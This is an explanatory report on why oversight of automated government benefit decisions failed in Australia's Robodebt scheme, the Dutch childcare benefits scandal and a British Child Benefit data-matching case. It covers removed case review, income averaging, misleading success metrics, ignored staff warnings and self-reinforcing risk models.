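# Why oversight of automated government decisions fails when review staff and error measurement are removed

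## How does a government agency find out that its automated decisions are wrong?

Government agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, how much they receive and who must repay money. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that staff issue without examining the case. A program repeats a mistake as consistently as it applies the law, and its output looks the same either way. An agency finds out that decisions are wrong only if people examine cases, count the mistakes and have the power to stop the system.

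Two scandals show what happens when an agency cannot find out that its decisions are wrong. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming benefit overpayments, began as a pilot in April 2015. It ran until November 2019, when, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for a debt. The legal scholar Carney (2026) reports 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and demanded back all the benefit they had ever received, sometimes over a tiny mistake. By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577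 parents who applied as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the compensation programme, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

### One decision, from data to debt

Suppose a woman works in a shop for half the year and receives unemployment payments for the other half. Her entitlement depends on what she earned each fortnight. Her employer reports her pay to the tax office, and software at Centrelink, the Australian benefit office, detects a difference between the annual total and the income she declared.

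Until July 2016, a compliance officer took over at this point. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, wrote the paper. The officer asked the woman for payslips. If she sent none, the officer generally wrote to her employer and used legal powers to obtain the payroll records, then typed the fortnightly amounts into a tool that calculated the debt. Guidelines allowed the officer to spread the annual total evenly over the period only after every other method had failed. The woman then received a notice of the debt, which she could pay or challenge.

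In that sequence, software found the mismatch and did the calculation, and people did the rest. An agency can divide the work in almost any other way. Software can also choose which mismatches to pursue, send the letters, accept or reject the evidence and issue the debt. Robodebt shifted most of the officer's work to the recipient and the computer. This was attractive because officers could investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the automated system, as Meers and colleagues report, generated about 20,000 letters a week.

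A decision to pay can also go wrong at each step, when a person or program accepts the claimant's facts, applies the rules to them and releases the money.

The pattern of errors depends on the kind of software. Centrelink's program followed rules that a programmer had written in advance, so it gave the same answer whenever the facts were the same. Carney describes Robodebt as little more than the full automation of an existing data match, with the human investigation removed. A bad rule produces the same mistake in every case it applies to, so an investigator who understands one error can use it to find all the others.

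A risk model is software that scores cases by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud, so that staff can select some for checking. Formally, someone else makes the decision, and the model's faults affect who gets checked. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that deficiencies in risk-based checking had made certain groups more likely to be suspected of fraud. Because staff focus on high-scoring cases, mistakes in low-scoring ones can also go unnoticed for years.

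An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a task itself, such as reading a file, requesting documents and drafting or issuing a decision. It may misread one letter and read the next correctly, so finding one mistake is less help in locating the others. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary instead of the file is relying on the work that needs checking.

### Where errors come to light

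A recent British case shows most of the ways an agency can learn of its mistakes. In August 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, began a national rollout of a scheme that matched Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data to find families who had left the country. The data wrongly showed some people as having left and never returned. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* mentions residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. According to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, HMRC suspended payments at once, without telling the families first. It later restored them in about 17,000 of 23,794 cases.

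Case review, in which a person examines a case and its evidence before the decision takes effect, is the earliest chance to catch a wrong automated decision. Its value depends on the evidence available to the reviewer. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC first checked its payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before any enquiry began, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC dropped this check for the rollout, and many more eligible claimants then lost their payments, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. The missing check may not account for all of the damage. If it had again removed 12%, about 2,900 of the 23,794 families would have kept their payments, though it might have removed more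 if the rollout included more people with ordinary jobs than the pilot did.

In the Dutch compensation programme, a fuller assessment identified about 14,740 parents as victims whom a quick first test had missed. The Dutch Ministry of Finance explains that the fuller assessment allowed more time, more information and more room for the parent's own account. Even a thorough reviewer can miss a fault in the rules they have to apply. Review is further weakened by automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it cannot find errors in cases that nobody opens.

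A quality sample is a random selection of finished decisions that trained staff decide again from the evidence, to estimate how many of all decisions are wrong. Because the selection is random, it can include people who never complained, people whom no risk model flagged and people who received too much. A small sample will often miss a rare error, and a sample of any size will miss a misreading of the law that the reviewers share. For example, staff who believed that averaged income proved a debt would have kept passing Robodebt decisions.

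Frontline staff often notice errors before they show up in statistics. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants in the travel-data rollout, and a call handler who hears the same story ten times in a morning has reason to suspect a problem, even if there is no form for recording it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better channels for such warnings and a duty on managers to have a process for answering them. However, individual staff cannot tell how widespread a problem is from their own calls, and they hear only from people who get in touch.

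Complaints have the same weakness to a greater degree. To complain, a person must receive the letter, understand it and suspect that the agency is wrong. Many of the people pursued under Robodebt were no longer Centrelink clients, and some never received the first notice because the agency had an old address. Few people complain about being paid too much, so complaints also underrepresent overpayments.

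Appeals examine a case more thoroughly, because a tribunal or a senior officer decides it afresh, but they are rare. Carney calculates that one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached external review. A better tribunal does not guarantee detection either. Australia's new review body has explicit powers to refer systemic problems to ministers and department heads, but it neither detected nor referred a later fault, in which automated benefit cancellations did not match the legislation. The department paused the cancellations itself, though Carney thinks it did so very late.

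That leaves auditors, ombudsmen, courts and the press, all outside the agency. They can ask whether a whole scheme is lawful or sensible, which rarely comes up when someone reviews a single file. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, from the Belfast news site The Detail, reports that auditors in the British case began work after a series of articles there and in the Guardian. By then the payments had stopped. Outsiders mostly arrive late, and they find only the errors that their chosen question covers and the agency's records show.

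### The five steps of detection

Whichever route an error takes, it stops only after someone sees the evidence, recognises the error, records it, counts it with other errors, and tells a person who can stop the system.

Imagine a city that pays a rent allowance to 50,000 households. Its software takes tenants' incomes from payroll reports, but when an employer sends a corrected report, the software adds the new figure to the old one instead of replacing it. In March, this doubles the recorded incomes of 500 tenants, and the software cuts their allowances. A caseworker opens one of the files and sees that the recorded income is twice the amount on the tenant's payslip. She works out what the software has done, restores the money and records the cause under a code for software faults. At the end of the month, an analyst finds forty entries under that code, up from two in February. He takes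 the list to the head of payments, who switches off the automatic cuts the same afternoon.

Without the code, the caseworker still spots the fault and restores the money, but the only entry the system accepts is "income updated", which her colleagues use thousands of times a month for ordinary pay rises. Nobody can tell the forty correct repairs apart from those routine entries. Although everyone has done their job properly, the analyst has nothing to count, the head of payments doesn't hear about the fault, and in April the software cuts several hundred more allowances.

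A weak step is less serious than a missing one. If caseworkers open only one file in ten, they will still see about fifty of the 500 errors, which is enough to raise the alarm. But if they have nowhere to record what the files contain, reading each one more carefully won't make up for it.

Real agencies have failed at each of these steps. The Ombudsman's office failed at recognition. Its investigators knew that Robodebt averaged annual income and that averaging could make a debt too high or too low. Yet Meers and colleagues judged the debts by the wrong test, calling them "accurate decisions" on the information Centrelink held.

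Centrelink did not tag Robodebt cases in its records. Carney explains that officials later had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings to find the cases that had reached the tribunal. This was not feasible for internal reviews, so nobody knows how many people asked Centrelink to reconsider a debt and gave up after it refused.

Without good records, the number of wrong decisions stays in dispute long afterwards, and an agency that tries to measure its errors years later faces reassessing every file. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that argued for a Royal Commission, estimated that Robodebt had raised debts against about 433,000 people, while the later figure was 526,000. The Dutch total is disputed because it may be too high. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents were not victims,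 according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that no sound conclusion was possible without reassessing every file.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that took office after Robodebt accused its predecessors of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. That is a political opponent's account, but it fits the dates, since public criticism was loud by December 2016 and averaging went on for almost three more years.

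Detection delay is the time between the first wrong decision of a given type and the agency's recognition of the fault. HMRC opened enquiries based on travel data from August to October 2025 and then paused to deal with the problems, a delay of two or three months. For Robodebt, the delay was more than four and a half years, counting from the pilot. Robodebt's end point is debatable because doubts about the scheme's legality had been raised but not pursued before the Cabinet adopted it.

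### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong in law or fact, whether or not anyone complains. In the invented city it is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%, if every other decision was right. The overturn rate is the share of challenged decisions that the agency or a tribunal changes on review or appeal. If twenty tenants appeal and fifteen win, the overturn rate is 75%. It would still be 75% if 5,000 decisions had been wrong instead of 500 and the same twenty tenants had appealed with the same results.

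An overturn rate also depends on which challenges are counted. In the Dutch compensation programme, 21% of decisions on objections went fully in the objector's favour and another 16% partly so. But almost half of the objections that the Dutch Ministry of Finance lists as closed never led to a decision, often because the parent had settled or withdrawn. It is hard to say whether the combined 37% is high or low without knowing what the government conceded in those settlements.

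An output measure counts work done or money saved, but does not show whether decisions were right. In the invented city, the accounts would record 500 cuts of €100 each as a saving of €50,000 a month, and a worse fault would produce a bigger saving. HMRC estimated that its travel-data scheme had saved £60 million gross and would return £14 for every £1 spent, where the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3. Yet in the same scheme, HMRC had to restore payments to about seven families in every ten. The National Audit Office also gives HMRC's estimate of all fraud and error in Child Benefit, which is £270 million, or 2.0% of spending. That estimate measures money and includes fraud by claimants, so it does not show how often HMRC itself decides wrongly.

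## What checks did Robodebt remove, and what did its managers measure instead?

For more than ten years before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used tax records to look for overpaid benefits. The work was slow and most mismatches were not investigated, but an officer normally tried to find out what a person had actually been paid before raising a debt.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes how the department chose which cases to investigate. The department sent about 80 million identities to the tax office and got about six million matches back. Its software ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" after an employer's name, and ranked the rest by the size of the income gap and the time the person had spent on benefits. That left roughly 300,000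 likely overpayments a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk.

The officer first checked what Centrelink already held and contacted the recipient if anything was unclear, since some differences had a simple explanation. The next step was a legal notice requesting payslips, followed if necessary by a request for the employer's fortnightly payroll records. The officer could add a 10% penalty to a debt after concluding that the person had withheld information or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income.

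This procedure left about 280,000 mismatches a year without investigation. From 2010–11 the department could store its matched data, so these mismatches accumulated. According to the Royal Commission's overview of its findings, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces at length, officials proposed to act on 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years. The Commission thought they were mistaken, because a mismatch does not prove an overpayment and the 20,000 files that officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

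### From the officer to the online form

The department removed its officers in stages. From July 2015 they worked through 100,000 mismatches in what Glenn calls the interim process, a manual version of the online system still being developed. Officers no longer asked employers for pay records, so the most important check disappeared a year before the software arrived, while officers were still handling every case. Instead of the legal notice, recipients got a letter inviting them to ring within 21 days. If a recipient did not ring, or gave incomplete information, the officer averaged the tax office figure and raised the debt by hand. Recipients who did ring could at least explain themselves to someone able to judge what they said.

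The software took over in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases, and the full rollout followed in September. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 reviews of individual mismatches, which it called interventions. That was almost forty times the old annual number.

An intervention began with an automatic letter to the recipient's online government account or last known address, giving them 21 days to go online and confirm their income. The Commission found that staff had deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number to push people towards the website. If the recipient had not gone online within 14 days, the system sent a reminder. Once the reminder's deadline had passed, the system spread the tax office figure evenly over the period of employment that the employer had reported, calculated any debt and sent the notice.

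Recipients who logged on could correct the figures or enter their pay in more detail. If the system did not accept their evidence, it generated an error for an officer to examine. But recipients could also just confirm the employer's name and the annual total, which might well be correct. The system then averaged that total, and nothing on the screen warned them that this could create a debt.

The Commission listed five differences from the earlier procedure:

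| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office income figure | A reason to review the file | Enough to raise a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it |
| Burden of proof | Officers gathered evidence from recipients and employers | Recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty |
| Averaging | Limited to certain cases, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the department received and accepted other information |
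| Officers | Took part in every review | Absent from most cases, by design |
| Period | One year at a time | Several years together, going back about five years |

These changes made one another worse. Robodebt asked people to prove earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful, and some recipients had left on bad terms and did not want to ask. An officer could have solved many of these problems by using the department's power to demand payroll records, but the department had stopped using it.

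The software could not replace the officer's judgement either. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission describing the automation as "extremely rigid", with business rules that allowed only predefined actions on the data it received.

### How averaging produced a debt

The shop worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and draws benefit for 13. Under a benefit rule simplified for this example, the first A$150 of income in a fortnight does not affect her payment, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She earns nothing while she draws benefit, so she is entitled to the full payment. She receives that amount and owes nothing.

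If her employer has reported only that she worked during the financial year, the software calculates as follows:

- Annual income: 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900
- Average over 26 fortnights: A$16,900 ÷ 26 = A$650
- Apparent overpayment per fortnight: (A$650 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$250
- Apparent debt for 13 fortnights on benefit: 13 × A$250 = A$3,250

With the 10% penalty, she would have to pay A$3,575.

The shop worker declared her income accurately and her employer reported the right total. The whole debt comes from the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have put all the income into the first half of the year and found no debt, but employers only had to give the financial year. An officer with the payroll records would have seen 13 payments followed by none and closed the file.

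Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose another person draws benefit all year, earns A$500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and declares none of it. Under the same simplified rule, the true overpayment is A$175 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$2,275. Averaging spreads the earnings over 26 fortnights at A$250 each, which reduces the calculated overpayment to A$50 a fortnight, or A$1,300. Glenn noted that averaging had favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others.

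Cases often mixed real debt with error. Glenn describes a woman, Ms C, who worked casually for several employers in 2013 while studying and receiving benefits. In 2016 the online system calculated that she owed A$4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment and later sent in payslips, but a debt collection agency still demanded immediate payment. In January 2017, a manual reassessment reduced the debt to A$507.55, so almost nine-tenths of the original demand was wrong.

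### What the 2015 pilot revealed

The department could have discovered the problem before the national rollout. In 2015 it tested the new approach on about 2,600 people, with staff carrying out the steps by hand. Glenn reports that 69.6% of interventions led to a debt, and the average debt was A$2,546. Only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office data. About 2% appealed, which was below the normal rate.

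Most interventions produced a debt and hardly anyone objected, which would have reassured a manager who wanted to know whether the process would run smoothly. The Commission was alarmed by the same results. It concluded, in a passage reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that at full scale 60% of the planned interventions would involve debts that were probably inaccurate, because they would rest on averaging. With 866,857 interventions in the original plan, that is about 520,000 debts.

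The Commission's 60% figure matches the share of people who did not get in touch, so it is an approximation. Some of them may have had no debt even on averaged income, since about 30% of all interventions ended without one. Another 20% of people made contact and accepted the tax office data, and the department would average their income too. If all these percentages refer to the same group, averaging affected 80% of cases, and between about 50% and 70% of all interventions ended in a debt based on it, which puts the Commission's figure in the middle of the range. Some of those debts would be right, because some people earn the same amount every fortnight, but the department could not tell which ones from the annual total alone.

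The pilot's designers wanted to test a new letter, compare ways of calculating the debt before or during a phone call, and see whether people would accept the tax office data. People's acceptance of the data was weak evidence that a debt was accurate, because they may not have known that a correct annual total can produce a false debt. The department could have checked a few hundred of the pilot debts against actual pay, because it still had the legal power to obtain payroll records.

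By the time of the pilot's final report, review officers had decided eight appeals and changed the outcome in seven, which is a small hint of what such a check might have found. Eight cases are far too few to estimate anything from, and most of the corrections were slight. Although it looked like good news, the low appeal rate gave no information about the debts that nobody had challenged.

According to the Commission, the department went ahead with the full rollout without properly evaluating either the pilot or the interim process. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people. They made up 76% of those subject to the online system, slightly above the upper end of the range calculated from the pilot.

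### Reviews completed and money saved

The savings forecast depended on keeping officers out of the process. The government expected the 2015 budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching incomes. The Commission considered it critical to those savings that most cases run online from start to finish. More checking would have raised costs and produced fewer debts, making the proposal less attractive.

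The proposal given to ministers on the Cabinet's spending committee left out averaging, the method the new process would use to find these debts, and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, had already advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared.

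Once the scheme was running, its managers judged success by how many reviews were completed and how much money was saved, according to the passages that Self Employed Australia reprints. Public announcements described success in similar terms. A ministerial press release from March 2016, during the interim process, was titled "Welfare compliance measures ahead of schedule" and is among the exhibits of the Robodebt Royal Commission.

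The shop worker's case shows why such measures cannot reveal a fault. An officer who spends an afternoon obtaining her pay records and finds that she owes nothing has completed one review and found no money to collect. Software that averages her income completes the same review at almost no cost, and the department can add A$3,250 to the debts it expects to recover. A manager who sees only the number of completed reviews and the expected recoveries will prefer the software's result, even though she owes nothing.

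Throughout 2016, senior managers put intense pressure on staff to complete reviews, and the minister received reports of unprecedented numbers of reviews and the resulting savings. The briefings did not mention staff concerns or problems with the system. The Commission nevertheless found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, knew that the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including notices based on averaging.

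The Australian Public Service Commission, which later examined officials' conduct, found that many highly experienced public servants had focused solely on delivering savings by reducing welfare fraud. This focus continued after the first wave of public criticism. After the department had changed parts of the system, Jason McNamara, an acting deputy secretary, told a Senate committee that the project had gone "quite well". He cited the savings and the number of reviews, Gizmodo Australia reports.

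The savings were unreliable even as a financial measure. The department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. It also had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries because the online system worked so badly. The Commission concluded that the scheme could never have reached the promised savings.

In about 20% of cases, the department contacted a recipient and then raised no debt. Critics took this to mean that one letter in five was a mistake. Glenn objected that the figure was not an error rate and that the old manual process had produced a similar one. He was right about what the figure meant, but it did not show whether the debts raised in the other 80% of cases were correct. Those cases would have included the shop worker, who received a debt notice for money she did not owe.

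The department could have found its actual error rate by checking a sample of debts against pay records. It had plenty of cases to sample, because it sent debt notices from its online system to 126,571 people in 2016 alone.

### What staff saw and were told to ignore

Compliance officers noticed the fault while they were still calculating debts by hand. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, an officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and the compliance staff help desk because she was worried that averaging would create debts where none existed. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her objection that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She called this a request to commit a fraudulent act.

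Taylor had recognised the error, understood its cause and told the people she was supposed to tell. Her emails would have allowed a manager to stop the averaging before the online rollout began. The Robodebt Royal Commission's exhibit list includes, next to her statement, an email with the subject "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary", which replied to a message of 25 January 2017 from the head of the department. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired in mid-2017, after her warnings had gone unheeded.

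In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker who dealt with income reviews took similar concerns to a journalist, saying that colleagues had warned the department that computer matching would lead to incorrect debts. Tudge dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after the matter reached him, but none of them addressed the incorrect debts. The same day, he asked the head of the department to call him about the allegations.

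A summary of the worker's account described five faults. The system counted some income twice because it misidentified employers or types of income. Glenn gives the example of a recipient who declared a job at "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's, while the tax office held a different name for the employer. The system also counted income it should have excluded, miscalculated the benefits people had received and added the penalty where it did not apply. Directions to staff also made it harder for compliance officers to correct errors.

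The worker's last allegation, and the most serious for human oversight, was that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the recipient or employer had already provided. This is only the worker's account to a journalist, but it fits Taylor's complaint a year earlier about having to ignore evidence. If it was true, officers could not use a payslip already on file to disprove a debt, and hiring more officers would not have helped while that instruction remained.

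An official media statement dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect. But the department found it necessary to introduce a manual check, which the Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

The department also paused the online system in January 2017 and changed it from February. Officers took over a case if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had no access to payslips or bank statements, or might have had certain kinds of income that were harder to assess. The new letters gave a phone number, and the department promised to try to phone people who had not responded after two reminders. These changes restored some of the work officers had done before 2015, but mainly for people who replied. The department still did not routinely ask employers for pay records, and it could still average the income of someone who did not reply.

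The scheme continued on this basis for more than two years. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission stated that most victims became targets after the faults were apparent in early 2017. This, too, is a political opponent's account, but the numbers support it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts from the online system. Even if each of the 100,000 interim cases had led to a debt against a different person, the total would have been about 200,000, well under half of the final 526,000.

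### Debts, refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government gave up the 794,000 debts, announcing that it would refund whatever people had paid towards debts based wholly or partly on averaging and reduce the unpaid debts to zero. According to the Commission's overview on barnoldlaw, about 381,000 people received A$746 million, an average of almost A$2,000 each, and the government wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

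Six victims also brought a class action for compensation on behalf of the rest, and the Federal Court of Australia approved a first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Members of the group received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that had not been available when the parties settled, and the victims' lawyers appealed.

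On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), listed a "fiasco in public administration" among the subjects of the case. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. Legal and other costs bring the settlement to A$548.5 million. The first payments are expected by the end of 2026 at the latest, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

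SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about A$2.41 billion, so the cancelled debts probably already include the A$746 million in refunds.

None of these sums shows how many of the debts were for the wrong amount. The government refunded debts based on averaged income whether or not the person had been overpaid, because averaging gave it no lawful basis for keeping the money. Some recipients, like Ms C, did owe money, but less than the government had claimed. The Commission could not establish how many of the recovered debts, once recalculated from payslips, were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

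## Why did Dutch officials not see that parents were wrongly accused of fraud?

Caseworkers at the Dutch tax office read parents' paperwork, managers discussed suspected fraud from weekly reports, and some officials warned ministers that repayment demands could push families deep into debt. The office still kept treating honest parents as fraudsters until 2019, partly because officials applied the benefit rules in a way that meant almost any fault in the paperwork could make a parent look as if they had taken thousands of euros.

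### How a small fault became a large debt

Childcare benefit dates from 2005. It covers part of the cost of childcare, with more for parents on low incomes, and parents must pay the rest. The benefits office, a department of the Dutch Tax Administration, pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of the House of Representatives' inquiry into the scandal, the office's computer system was so inadequate until 2011 that staff could check claims only after payment, sometimes five years later.

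When the government pays childcare benefit in advance, an honest parent can end up in debt. Maaike van Tuyll, the official in charge of childcare at the Ministry of Social Affairs, told the inquiry that misjudging the hours of care by half an hour a day could add up to a €1,200 difference by the end of the year. She said about 15% of parents faced large repayments even though they met all the conditions.

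Much harsher debts came from what officials called the "all or nothing" approach. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €11,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and must pay €1,000 herself, but she can prove that she paid only €900. The benefits office could respond in at least three ways:

- Reclaim the missing €100.
- Cut the benefit by 10%, because 10% of her own contribution is missing, and reclaim €1,000.
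- Decide that she was entitled to nothing that year and reclaim €10,000.

The office reclaimed the full €10,000 in such cases. A missing signature could have the same result, even if the mother had already spent all the money on childcare. The law did not explicitly require full repayment. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, recommended a lower benefit and an individual assessment of each case, although he thought a case could also be made for the strict approach. The highest administrative court then upheld that approach until October 2019.

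Parents who could not pay at once could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their means. Officials refused if they thought the debt probably resulted from malice or gross negligence. Parents then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000, and could lose their car or home if they fell behind. Officials applied this label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, often because a parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had stopped.

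In 2020 the government checked a random selection of these cases and found that, by that year's standards, the label was unjustified in 94% of them. Some cases had no clear evidence of malice or gross negligence, and in others officials had not properly recorded their reasons or had never given them to the parent. The files therefore rarely supported the accusation, though this does not mean that 94% of these people were innocent. A similar check in 2013 might have revealed the problem six years before officials stopped using the label to refuse repayment plans.

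### What the risk model did

The computer system introduced in 2011 let the tax office check more applications before paying. Pressure to do so grew in 2013, after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible for the tax office, promised parliament tougher measures and warned that law-abiding people might have to wait longer for their money.

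The office used a risk model with several dozen indicators to choose which applications to check. The House of Representatives inquiry describes the model as self-learning, meaning it derived its scoring from examples of correct and incorrect applications. A caseworker examined each selected application by hand and could ask the parent for more documents.

Officials, not the model, set debts and declared people fraudsters. But the model influenced whose paperwork officials searched for faults, and the all-or-nothing approach made those faults very expensive for parents.

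One of the indicators was Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the office had used applicants' nationality for this indicator at least from March 2016 to October 2018, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality could affect a parent's chance of a check even when nothing was wrong with the application. The parliamentary inquiry did not investigate this because risk profiles that included nationality fell outside its remit.

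The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they also faced the largest repayment demands when a caseworker found a fault. Because officials used a financial threshold to decide whether to consider malice or gross negligence, they often applied that label to people with the highest debts and the lowest incomes.

A high score is not evidence of any particular fault. Because the score combines several dozen indicators, a caseworker cannot tell from the score alone whether the applicant's nationality or something in the application raised it. If the caseworker then finds a missing signature, the score looks justified, even though the missing signature may not have affected it.

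### A model taught by past checks

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, analyzes the Tax Administration using systems-theoretic process analysis. Engineers use this method for safety-critical systems with software controls. They map who or what controls each part of the system, which actions each controller can take and what information comes back. They then look for ways those actions could cause harm, even if no part has broken down.

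The researchers found three failures of control. The first was in a central database of fraud signals, which are reports or other signs that someone might be cheating. Several divisions could enter and update signals, but they followed different procedures. Caseworkers found it hard to tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal, so they could not easily judge whether it was still valid.

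The second failure was a feedback loop. The Tax Administration kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and they stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years. If a new signal about one of them came in, a risk model flagged it and sent it to a caseworker, so suspicion led to more checks. Until 2019, the Tax Administration also used data from the list to train and test the risk models that selected people for checks.

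An invented example shows how such a loop can produce data that seem to justify it. Two districts, North and South, each send in 1,000 applications, and 10% of each district's applications contain a small fault. Caseworkers check 500 applications from North and find 50 faults, then check 100 from South and find 10. The office records every unchecked application as correct, so its data show a fault rate of 5% in North and 1% in South.

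A model trained on these records will rate North as five times as risky. The next year, caseworkers follow the model and make the same number of checks, 580 in North and 20 in South. If the true fault rate is still 10% in both districts, they find 58 faults in North and two in South. The recorded fault rate is then 5.8% in North and 0.2% in South, so North looks 29 times as risky. Checking a random selection of applications from each district would reveal the mistake, but testing the model against the same records would not.

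The office could remove this distortion by training the model only on applications that someone has checked. But if caseworkers are stricter with people they already suspect, they will still record more faults in those people's applications. The checks that followed Dutch fraud investigations were meant to be strict, and officials called them "zero tolerance".

The third failure was a misunderstanding about a checkbox marked "1x1". Enbergs and colleagues explain that the mark meant a caseworker still had to assess the person. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took it to mean proven fraud, so they believed the person had no right to a personal repayment plan.

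The analysis is only two pages long and takes its facts about the list and the checkbox from a 2021 study by the consultancy PwC. The researchers do not estimate how many parents each failure harmed or how much the feedback loop changed the models' selections. They also already knew the outcome of the scandal they were explaining. They identify plausible ways for harm to arise, but we cannot tell from their work whether the same method, used in 2013, would have picked out the dangerous faults from all the others an analyst might have listed.

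### When every client of an agency became a suspect

Many parents came under suspicion without the use of a risk model. In August 2013, senior tax officials set up a team to pursue people who organised fraud for others, including the owners of childcare agencies. The team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, could recommend that the benefits office check an agency's clients. Until mid-2016, the office often responded by announcing that it would stop all the clients' benefits on a future date unless they proved they were entitled to them.

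The best-known case, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency called Dadim. The House of Representatives inquiry reconstructed it as follows:

- In 2011, a municipal health service sent in two reports about the agency.
- In late 2013, investigators visited 16 childminders.
- On 10 April 2014, benefits managers decided to stop payments to about 302 parents. One of them, who also worked for CAF, issued the order with little or no explanation.
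- In late May 2014, investigators inspected the agency itself. After talks with prosecutors and the tax office's criminal investigators, they concluded that there was no evidence of fraud there.

The office still kept pursuing the parents. It asked them for large numbers of documents, rejected almost all of their claims and demanded that they repay the benefit they had received in 2012, 2013 and 2014. It did not explain in its decisions which documents were missing or wrong, so parents had little chance of correcting the problems.

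An official ordered a stop to 302 families' payments before anyone had investigated the individual parents, which made the order an automated decision. Caseworkers later searched the parents' documents for reasons to lift a suspicion that the office had already acted on.

Senior officials knew the method would hurt innocent people. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the Tax Administration's managing director, described the clients in such investigations as 80% "bad" and 20% "good". He later told the inquiry that he had meant this as a warning and had assumed the percentages without any particular evidence. Even if those percentages were right, about 60 of the 302 families in CAF 11 would have been innocent. Peter Veld, the head of the Tax Administration, accepted the approach.

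That month, the managers also lowered the standard for stopping benefits from serious doubt to reasonable doubt. They added CAF's files to the sources for risk selection, so an investigator's suspicions could now influence whom the office selected for checks.

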